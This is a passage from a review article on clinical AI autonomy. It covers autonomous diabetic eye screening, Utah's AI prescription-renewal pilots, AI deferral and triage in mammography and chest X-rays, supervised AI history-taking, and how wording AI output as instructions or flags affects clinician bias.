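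The follow-up results need more care because the two percentages that Wolf and colleagues compare cover different kinds of participants. The system flagged 25 participants, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. The figure for the referral group was 22%, but it covers everyone with a referral, while the 64% covers only young people who had just heard that they might have eye disease. In absolute numbers, 16 participants in the AI group and 18 in the referral group saw a specialist, and none of those 18 had the disease. The AI directed specialist visits to people with a positive result without increasing the number of visits.

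Many of those positive results were probably false alarms. A retina specialist checked all the AI group's images because the FDA had not cleared the system for people under 22. Compared with the specialist's readings, the system had 100% sensitivity and 78.9% specificity, which implies that only about 10 of the 25 participants it flagged had referable disease.

Some of the benefit may come from getting the result immediately. Wolf and colleagues cite RAIDERS, a randomised trial in which an AI gave patients their results immediately. Follow-through was 30% higher than among patients who waited three to five days for a result by telemedicine. Immediate results are easier to provide with an autonomous system because no human grader has to be available, but a grader on call could also provide them.

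Autonomous AI may also make clinics with too many patients more productive. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with three retina specialists at a hospital in Bangladesh where patients arrive without appointments. On all 105 clinic days in the trial, eligible patients with diabetes who agreed to take part had the AI examination. On 51 randomly assigned days, those whom the system cleared went home without seeing a specialist. On the other 54, the clinic ignored the result and every patient saw a specialist.

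The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour on AI days and 1.14 on the other days, a gain of 40%. The gain came from the 331 patients who finished their visits on the AI's result alone. The specialists did not work faster, since dividing the patients they saw by the hours they worked gives about 1.12 an hour in both groups.

Among participants who saw a specialist, disease was more severe on AI days, so the system had directed specialists' time to sicker people. Even so, the specialists scheduled no more treatments per day for diabetic eye disease (0.61 on AI days and 0.70 on other days, a difference that could be due to chance). The trial shows that the clinic can serve more people, but it doesn't establish whether this prevents more vision loss. Judged against human graders, the system had a sensitivity of 93.9%, so it would clear about 6 in every 100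 patients with referable disease. As a precaution, the researchers told cleared patients to have a general eye examination in three months instead of a year.

All three trials have at least one author affiliated with the manufacturer, which also paid for the first. Evidence from routine use is less controlled. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* is a meta-analysis of six studies published between 2021 and 2024. In one US cohort it includes, 35.5% of patients attended follow-up within three months after AI-assisted screening, compared with 12% without it. The patients were not randomly assigned, so clinics that adopted AI may also have been better at chasing up appointments.

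### Prescription renewal in Utah

A positive result from the eye system leads to an examination by a person, but a renewed prescription leads to the patient taking a drug, so a mistake has a more direct effect. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced the first state-approved US programme that lets an AI take part in decisions about renewals (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Doctronic, a health technology company, supplies the system.

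A patient proves their identity and chooses a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The system checks the earlier prescription and asks about side effects and changes in health. It can then propose a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the system covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

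Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a plan for doctors to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI system handles that class by itself. This could miss rare harms. Even if doctors found no harmful renewals among the 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit of a 95% interval).

Doctronic's system has so far only given advice, although news reports described its pilot as prescribing without a doctor. As of October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every prescription renewal before it reached the pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

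Utah has published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system proposed renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these proposals. The system passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered this appropriate for 69% of them and overcautious for the rest.

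For every 1,000 requests, the system would propose about 720 renewals. In about 65 of those, the doctor would want more information first, such as a laboratory result. Without the review, those 65 prescriptions would go straight to the pharmacy. Most might be harmless, since a doctor who asks for more information has not necessarily found an error. After about three months of the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the reported disagreements carried no more than "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

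The 91% may overstate how often an independent doctor would agree. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample is small and that the reviewers are Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. The reviewers also relied on the information the system had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it failed to ask about something important. A better check would have independent doctors interview a random sample of the same patients without seeing the AI's proposal.

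### Objections to automated renewal

In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and argued that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose needs to change. The state replied that doctors were reviewing every recommendation and that the AI could not change treatment plans. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address what happens when that review ends.

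In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says that a patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to work out whether the drug is causing it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the AI performs more checks than a doctor does in a typical visit. More checks would help if the patient reports the right facts, but the published agreement rates don't show how often patients do.

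Doctronic's system can access pharmacy records of dispensed drugs, but not necessarily the patient's blood tests, new diagnoses or hospital notes. It could therefore miss that a patient has developed kidney disease since the last prescription, or that a hospital doctor stopped the drug last week.

The state responds in its memorandum that human prescribers often lack this information too. Emergency doctors and telehealth services prescribe without full records, and pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. Requiring full records would also exclude patients without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. The memorandum cites an estimate of 125,000 US deaths a year associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, although only some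 of these deaths would be due to difficulty getting a renewal.

The memorandum acknowledges that the comparison with human prescribers has a weakness, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them. Long-term treatment is also where missing information about recent changes matters most. The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or book a free video appointment.

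It reasoned that the list already excluded the riskiest drugs. But the same document proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring blood tests for patients on several others, including blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone. The original list therefore included drugs that need more monitoring than the pilot provided. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state kept the programme but dropped two drugs.

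Newer pilots are moving towards autonomy on a clearer timetable. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering Utah patients new prescriptions for eight topical acne treatments, using software that assesses their photographs and medical history. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. From the 101st patient, the software sends prescriptions without prior review. A doctor reviews those for the next 400 patients weekly, after they are sent, and will later check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Even if the first 100 reviews find no harmful errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, but the likely harms, such as redness and peeling, are milder than those of a wrong heart drug.

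Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a second company, August AI, whose refills will also move from review beforehand to review afterwards.

### One model in both roles

To test whether a clinician's review helps, researchers would have to run the same model, with the same threshold, on every patient, then randomly assign each patient either to have the result take effect at once or to have a clinician review it and decide. In the pivotal eye trial, a reviewer could have caught up to 25 missed patients and spared up to 65 others an unnecessary referral, but could also have wrongly cleared some of the 173 patients the system had correctly flagged. Only a randomized comparison would show whether reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

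Several studies come close to this design but don't randomise between AI as adviser and AI as autonomous decision-maker. The Bangladesh trial ran the same model on both kinds of clinic day, but it compared acting on the result with ignoring it, and the specialists never used the output as advice. RAIDERS varied both how soon patients got their results and whether an AI produced them.

Researchers studied NaIA-RD in more than 42,000 patients in Spain. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that the system improved general practitioners' sensitivity when it advised them. Used autonomously, it reduced clinicians' workload more than fourfold without missing a sight-threatening case. The same model was used in both roles, but the evidence comes from a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised one.

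Comparisons between clinics can mislead even when the product is the same. IDx-DR assisted human graders in the US cohort where 35.5% of patients attended follow-up, and acted alone in the Johns Hopkins trial, where 64% of flagged participants attended. The difference can't be attributed to autonomy, because the trial's participants were young people who heard the result in person, received a scripted explanation and had six months to attend, while the cohort's patients were 55 on average and had three months.

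Comparing an advisory system with a different autonomous product doesn't isolate the clinician's effect, because the products also differ in accuracy and thresholds. Suppose a clinician using an advisory system finds 95% of cases and a different autonomous system finds 87%. The clinician may have improved on the advisory model's result, or may have worsened it if the model alone would have found 97%.

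Utah's pilots will soon use the same models first as advisers and then as autonomous decision-makers. Comparing the two phases would be another before-and-after study, so the state would learn more by randomly choosing which eligible renewals still go to a doctor first.

### Conditions for autonomy

IDx-DR checks only for diabetic retinopathy. This narrow task can be tested thoroughly, but a negative result gives little information about the rest of the eye. In the pivotal trial, the system did not flag six of the 11 patients who had a sign that can indicate glaucoma. An eye specialist might have noticed it. Deciding whether to renew a prescription is a broader task, even though the answer is also yes or no, because whether a drug still suits a patient can depend on almost anything that has happened to them since the last prescription.

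An autonomous system is also easier to test when its input is standardized. The eye system always receives four photographs from a specified camera and rejects those of poor quality. Doctronic's system relies partly on what patients report, and an image-quality check cannot detect symptoms that a patient forgets to mention or chooses to hide.

Both systems refer uncertain cases to a clinician. This is a safe default only if the patient actually sees one. In the Johns Hopkins trial, 9 of the 25 flagged participants had not seen a specialist after six months. Patients waiting for a doctor to renew a prescription can also run out of a necessary drug.

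Finally, someone has to be liable for mistakes. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says that the eye system's manufacturer assumes contractual liability in place of the clinician, and calls the arrangement exceptional. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. But its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026, the state's memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the damages limit for renewals in the pilot.

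Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has criticised the pilot's contract as unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if a patient is harmed. Nolla's prescriptions raise a similar question, because each one carries a clinician's name even though no clinician writes it.

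## Dividing cases between the AI and the clinician

A screening programme can let the AI decide the clearest cases and pass the rest to a clinician. Researchers call this deferral. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where nearly all the women are healthy and many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram.

### Two thresholds and three outcomes

The AI gives each examination a score, for example from 0 for the least suspicious to 1 for the most. The programme then sets two thresholds. Below the lower one, the AI clears the woman and she gets a normal result. Above the upper one, the AI flags her and she goes straight to further tests. Radiologists read everything in between. (The autonomous eye systems, by contrast, send a patient on without a result only when the photographs are unusable.)

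Raising the lower threshold saves radiologists more reading but clears more women who have cancer. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women and two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI clears the 5,000 women with the lowest scores, 2 of whom have cancer, and readings fall from 20,000 to 10,000. The radiologists might have missed those cancers too. If they would have found 75% of them, using the AI adds an expected 1.5 missed cancers. The table adds two higher thresholds, with invented numbers.

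| Examinations cleared | Cancers among them | Readings left | Expected cancers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 7,000 | 6 | 6,000 | 4.5 |
| 8,500 | 16 | 3,000 | 12 |

Letting the AI clear the first 5,000 cases saves about 6,700 readings for each cancer missed. Clearing the next 2,000 saves about 1,300 per cancer missed, and clearing the last 1,500 saves 400. A programme short of radiologists might let the AI clear the first 5,000 cases but not the last 1,500.

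The upper threshold can offset the loss. If the AI flags 100 women and 3 of them have cancers that both radiologists would have missed, the programme finds more cancers than before, even after clearing half its examinations. But the healthy women among the 100 also have further tests, which some of them would have avoided if the radiologists had decided.

If the radiologists would have missed both cancers among the cleared women, this method counts no loss, although both women still have cancer. To find the cancers everyone missed, researchers have to follow the women and count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening.

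### MASAI: one radiologist or two

The MASAI trial in Sweden, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software sent each mammogram to one radiologist or, if it was high-risk, to two. It also showed the radiologists suspicious findings. At least one radiologist read every examination, and the software never decided a woman's result.

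*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that only one radiologist read each of about 90% of examinations in the AI group. That works out at 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which fits the reported 44% fall in workload. Screening also found more cancers in the AI group, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

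If single readers were missing cancers, more interval cancers should have appeared afterwards. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio was 0.65 to 1.18, so the result was just within that limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval is also compatible with no reduction.

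Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found, so it rises whenever screening finds more. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced later, for instance at the next screening, or would never have made the woman ill (overdiagnosis). Overdiagnosis is a particular worry with in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that sensitivity for in-situ cancers did not improve (90.7% with AI, 91.8% without), so the gain was in invasive ones. That makes overdiagnosis a less likely explanation for most of the gain,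 but doesn't exclude it.

The trial can't separate the effect of sending high-risk mammograms to two radiologists from the effect of the marks on the images. Kristina Lång, one of the researchers, told AuntMinnie that her team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists performed on low-risk and high-risk examinations.

### PRAIM: a tag and a second look

Radiologists made all the decisions in PRAIM, a German study of AI in breast cancer screening. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether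 to recall the woman for more tests.

The AI, a product called Vara MG, used two thresholds. It tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the radiologist first read the mammogram unaided. If they called it normal, an alert then marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. The AI showed nothing for the remaining examinations.

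Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their reading in 1,077. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and follow-up is needed to find out how many of those rejections were wrong.

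After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, which is 17.6% more with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Screening found 1.4 in-situ cancers per 1,000 with AI and 0.8 without, so overdiagnosis is a bigger concern in this study than in MASAI.

The adjustment was essential because radiologists chose whether to open the AI's viewer for each examination, and they could already see the "normal" tag in the worklist. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI's viewer and switched to their old software for the others, partly because it had better tools for difficult images. Easy cases therefore accumulated in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were equally likely to be in either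 group. When they applied the same method to a made-up intervention, they found almost no effect (0.8%), which is reassuring, though the evidence is still weaker than MASAI's, which came from random assignment.

In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the AI had tagged "normal" and found 20 cancers, or about one per 95 recalls. Among the other women, they found about one cancer per 6 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if the AI had cleared every woman tagged "normal" without a radiologist reading her examination. Cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15% lower.

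Removing the 59% of examinations that carried the tag in the AI group would cut reading time by only about 46%, because tagged examinations took an average of 39 seconds to read and the rest took 67.

The 20 cancers may understate what a careful reader would find. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged examinations in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. Perhaps the tag made radiologists less watchful in the AI's viewer, where they spent a median of 16 seconds on these mammograms. But the AI group recalled tagged women slightly more often than the control group did (1.2% against 1.1%), which seems inconsistent with inattention. With only 45 cancers in total, chance or the radiologists' choice of viewer could also explain the difference.

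### Examinations that no radiologist reads

A Spanish study, AITIC, tested this kind of clearance prospectively in 31,301 women. Every examination went through both standard double reading and an AI strategy, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, by ScreenPoint Medical, which sells the AI. In the AI strategy, low-risk examinations needed no radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

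The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, according to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer (2026). But it also raised recalls by 14.8%, which failed the study's non-inferiority test. In PRAIM's simulation, by contrast, clearing examinations reduced recalls. Clearing an examination can't cause a recall, so the increase must come from the examinations that radiologists read with AI support. Recalls rose only with two-dimensional mammograms, while both detection and recalls stayed stable with three-dimensional ones.

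Every woman in AITIC also had the standard double reading, so nobody depended on the AI's clearance alone. This protected the participants and let the researchers compare both strategies on the same women, but it does not show how a programme would perform without the double reading.

An AI can also take the place of one of the two radiologists. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) simulated this with the records of 50,000 women from two British centres. Cases went to arbitration when the AI and the first radiologist disagreed, and 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. The final decisions were no less accurate than those of two human readers, within a 5% margin.

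The arbitrators correctly overruled many of the AI's unnecessary recalls, but they also overruled it for some women whose cancers were found later, between screenings or at the next one. Replacing a reader with the AI therefore moves the problem of clinicians rejecting good advice to arbitration, where a human still decides whether to believe the AI.

Pooled results are more modest than those of MASAI or PRAIM. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering 1.03 million screens. Programmes that used AI for triage found about as many cancers as those with double reading (ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.07). Halving the work without finding fewer cancers would still be valuable.

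*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review of work published up to 2025, concludes that nobody has produced the evidence needed for AI to replace radiologists entirely. The review predates AITIC and MASAI's interval-cancer results, but neither changes that conclusion, because a radiologist still read every woman's mammogram in both trials.

### Learning which cases to pass on

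When the AI is unsure about a case, passing it to a clinician helps only if the clinician is more likely to be right. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes CoDoC, a system built on this idea. CoDoC sits on top of an existing diagnostic AI and uses only that AI's score, so hospitals can add it to products whose inner workings they can't see or change.

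To train CoDoC, a hospital collects past cases and records three things for each: the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. CoDoC then works out, for each score, whether the clinicians or the AI did better. Take a score of 0.3, at which the AI would call the mammogram normal. Passing such cases to a radiologist gains the cancers that the radiologist finds and costs the healthy women whom the radiologist recalls. If w is the weight that the hospital gives to sensitivity over specificity, then

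advantage of deferring = w × (share of all cancers that score 0.3 and the radiologist finds) − (1 − w) × (share of all healthy women who score 0.3 and the radiologist recalls)

Suppose these shares are 4% and 1%, and w is 0.5. The advantage is 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015, so the case goes to the radiologist. At a score of 0.05, the shares might be 0.2% and 1.5%. The advantage is then 0.001 − 0.0075 = −0.0065, so the AI decides. At scores where the AI would flag the woman, the radiologist does better than the AI by clearing healthy women and worse by missing cancers.

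When the training cases include few cancers, these shares fluctuate from one score to the next, and many thresholds fit the data equally well. CoDoC smooths the shares into curves before choosing thresholds. Dvijotham and colleagues found that this worked better than searching directly for the best thresholds when the training set was small, but made almost no difference when it was large.

In a test on the stored mammograms of 25,856 British women, CoDoC cut recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 compared with double reading, while finding the same number of cancers. Readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

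CoDoC's results for tuberculosis were mixed. Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to five commercial AI products that read chest X-rays from Dhaka to decide who needed a sputum test. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5 percentage points for three products but didn't improve the two most accurate ones. To check whether CoDoC itself was at fault, the researchers let it learn from the same cases used to test it and use up to ten separate deferral regions. Even with these advantages, it barely improved on those two products. Their scores didn't distinguish the cases where radiologists would do better, so no rule based on those scores would have helped much.

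All these results are simulations on past cases. They assume that radiologists would decide deferred cases the same way they did when those cases were mixed in with thousands of ordinary ones. Later work has extended the method but has not settled whether this assumption holds. For example, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) used a similar rule for liver scarring and needed a radiologist for 8% to 26% of scans in its test sets.

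### Normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are an obvious candidate for clearance by AI because they are so common. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) estimate that they make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging, and that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. Oxipit's ChestLink was the first product to get a European CE mark for autonomously reporting chest X-rays with no abnormality. UK law still requires a human to sign each report.

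A system like this needs very high sensitivity, since no radiologist will see the X-rays it clears. Nash and colleagues report that studies have achieved more than 99%, but with specificities of only 28% to 67%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chest X-rays are abnormal. With 99% sensitivity, the AI wrongly clears one of them. If its specificity is 28%, it also clears 252 of the 900 normal X-rays, and radiologists still have to read about three-quarters of the total. With the same sensitivity but 67% specificity, it clears 603 normal X-rays, and radiologists have to read about 40% of the total.

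The saving also depends on what counts as normal. In a 2023 study that Nash and colleagues discuss, Plesner and colleagues called a film "normal" only if it showed no abnormality, not even old changes or harmless variations in anatomy. They called films with minor findings that don't matter "unremarkable". An AI that clears unremarkable films as well as normal ones will save more work in elderly patients, few of whom have completely normal lungs, but someone has to decide which findings don't matter.

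Reporting an X-ray as "normal" may not be enough, even when that is correct. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows. A radiologist can recommend the scan after reading the request form, but an AI that is given only the image lacks the information to do so.

*Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes a cautious version of this approach at a clinic in Singapore. From January 2025, a family doctor there could act at once on a chest X-ray that the AI had triaged as normal. A radiologist reported the X-ray by the next day, so an AI error would last about a day. This gave patients faster answers but did not reduce the radiologists' work.

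### Separate roles instead of assistance

Harvard medical AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and cardiologist Eric Topol argued in a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology* that AI and radiologists should have separate responsibilities instead of working on every case together. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one of their models, in which the AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

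Their reason is that clinicians who work on a case with an AI can defer to it too readily (automation bias) or give its good advice too little weight, as already seen in radiologists. Neither can happen if the AI decides the case alone.

The mammography studies only partly support this argument. PRAIM's simulation supports leaving the "normal" examinations to the AI. But most of the extra cancers detected in PRAIM were found because the alert made radiologists look again, which is the kind of assistance Rajpurkar and Topol want to move away from. The alert may have worked because it appeared rarely and only after the radiologist had reached a view. The evidence so far supports separate roles for clear cases and carefully limited assistance for the rest, which is roughly what Rajpurkar and Topol's case-allocation model allows.

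In a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal, Rajpurkar says AI is not yet ready for the broadest version. He describes the turning point as AI that can manage the range of tasks a senior trainee handles. He also suggests that independent bodies certify such systems.

### An AI that takes the history

The work can also be divided by task, so that the AI does the first part of every case and a physician does the last. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with guardrailed AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. It asks about symptoms and medical history, lists possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow the list. A second program checks each reply and rewrites any that would give the patient individual medical advice.

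The system then writes a note with its proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the full conversation, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis or treatment plan until the physician has approved it. The physician doesn't have to be present during the interview, so they can review cases when they have time.

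Actors played out each of 60 patient scenarios with the AI, with an early-career physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all working under the same ban on giving advice. The AI listed the correct diagnosis first in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The supervising physicians accepted 93.3% of the AI's messages, with or without edits.

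Independent physicians judged that the supervisors' edits improved the diagnostic quality of the AI's cases in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Editing improved 12 of the early-career physicians' cases. Supervision helped more when the first draft was worse, as expected, since a worse draft leaves more room for improvement. However, the overall change in the AI's cases was not statistically significant, and the judges may have valued different things from the supervisors, who often shortened the AI's long notes.

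Like the doctors who review Doctronic's renewals, the supervisors depended on what the AI had asked. The AI asked about roughly 64% of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed, more than either human group did. Nobody would be expected to ask about all of them, but a supervisor who wanted to know about the rest had to request another consultation.

Supervision took about 40% less physician time than full text consultations did in an earlier study. The study of supervision did not involve real patients. The human groups had no training in an unfamiliar way of working, so their scores probably understate what they can do, as Google's researchers, who ran the study, also say.

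### Rare misses, drift and harder cases

The most basic objection to letting the AI clear cases is that the harm is rare and hard to see. In the worked example, 2 of 5,000 cleared women have cancer. Nash and colleagues point out that when radiologists stop reading the cleared films, hospitals lose the usual audits, which compare one reader's reports with another's. They suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the cleared films instead.

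That is sensible, but like Utah's plan to check 250 renewals, it could miss rare harms. If radiologists reread 250 of the 5,000 cleared mammograms, the sample will contain 0.1 cancers on average. If the AI deteriorated until it cleared 8 women with cancer in every 5,000, about two-thirds of such audits would still contain no cancer. Interval cancers would reveal the problem, perhaps two years later. Random rereading works better for chest X-rays, where abnormalities are more common.

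An AI's accuracy can deteriorate when a hospital buys a new scanner, serves different patients or changes how it defines disease. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI alongside normal care at 12 British sites, its scores no longer suited the thresholds they had set, and they had to recalibrate. Nobody's care depended on the AI in that study, but in an autonomous programme the wrong threshold would have cleared too many women or too few until somebody noticed.

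A programme can watch for this without waiting for cancers to appear. If the AI's scores shift so that it clears 60% of examinations instead of the usual 50%, staff can see the change within days. This check would miss an AI that clears the usual number of women but picks the wrong ones. Once staff know about a problem, retuning the thresholds can help. Dvijotham and colleagues found that a diagnostic AI had become less accurate at one American site. After they trained CoDoC on local cases, the combined system outperformed both the AI and the radiologists.

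The last objection is about the effect on clinicians. In the worked example, the AI clears half of the mammograms, which removes the straightforward cases and nearly doubles the proportion with cancer among the rest. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists may tire faster and make more mistakes on a list of difficult films. Radiologists may also lose their sense of what a normal mammogram looks like and begin to call healthy patients abnormal, and trainees would have fewer chances to learn what is normal.

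None of the studies here measured these effects over several years. A programme could reduce the risk by leaving some low-scoring examinations in the radiologists' lists without marking them. This gives up part of the saving, but those examinations can also be used for audit and teaching.

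## Wording the output as an instruction, a flag or information

When a case reaches a clinician, the designer must decide how to word the AI's output. For the patient recovering from bowel surgery, the same estimate could appear as "start antibiotics", as "flagged for risk of sepsis" or simply as "30%". The first wording is prescriptive because it is an instruction, while the other two are descriptive because they give information about the patient and leave the clinician to decide what to do.

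### Police or medical help

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested both styles on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read summaries of eight calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

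The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Different participants saw the same call with different identities, so only the man's stated identity could cause a consistent difference in their responses.

One group had no AI, and the other four had advice from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained one version to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, and another to treat everyone alike. Some participants saw the advice as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and others as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model's output was medical help, the first group saw an instruction to call for it, and the second saw no flag.

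The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% intervals. A ratio of 1 means identity made no difference, and a ratio of 1.54 would raise a 30% chance of a police call to 40%.

| Comparison | No AI | Biased AI, instruction | Biased AI, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American or white | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
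| Non-experts: African-American or white | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Non-experts: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Participants showed no clear bias without AI. They became biased when a biased AI gave them instructions, but stayed even-handed when it only raised flags. Clinical experience gave little protection against the AI's bias. The study's design may partly explain the lack of bias without AI, since the summaries stated race and religion outright. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name or an accent might have triggered more prejudice.

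A clear effect in one group and none in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. Dividing the published ratio for instructions by the one for flags gives a rough comparison. Among clinicians, the disparity for Muslim men was 1.9 times as large with instructions as with flags (95% interval about 1.1 to 3.3). For African-American men it was 1.4 times as large (0.8 to 2.4), a difference that could be due to chance.

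The evidence that instructions had more influence is firmer. When the biased AI told clinicians to call the police, their odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high as when it recommended medical help, which would raise a 30% chance to 55%. Its flags had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.87). With the unbiased AI, the ratio was 2.74 for instructions and 1.57 for flags, so flags did have some influence on clinicians. Flags from either model had no clear effect on non-experts.

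### Why a flag may leave the decision open

The participants' rule for calling the police depended on how likely the man was to turn violent and how likely violence had to be to justify the call. A flag addresses only the first judgement, whereas an instruction settles both.

Suppose a clinician would call the police if the chance of violence were above 50%, but the designer has set the model's threshold at 20%. For a man with a 30% chance, a model that gives instructions would output one to call the police. If the output were a flag instead, the clinician could agree that there is some risk and still send medical help, because the clinician's own threshold would still apply.

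Adam and colleagues similarly suggest that flags left clinicians enough leeway to use their own judgement. But a clinician who believes a false flag will overestimate the risk of violence and may call the police. The experiment recorded which service each participant sent, so it can't distinguish those who applied their own threshold from those who ignored the flag.

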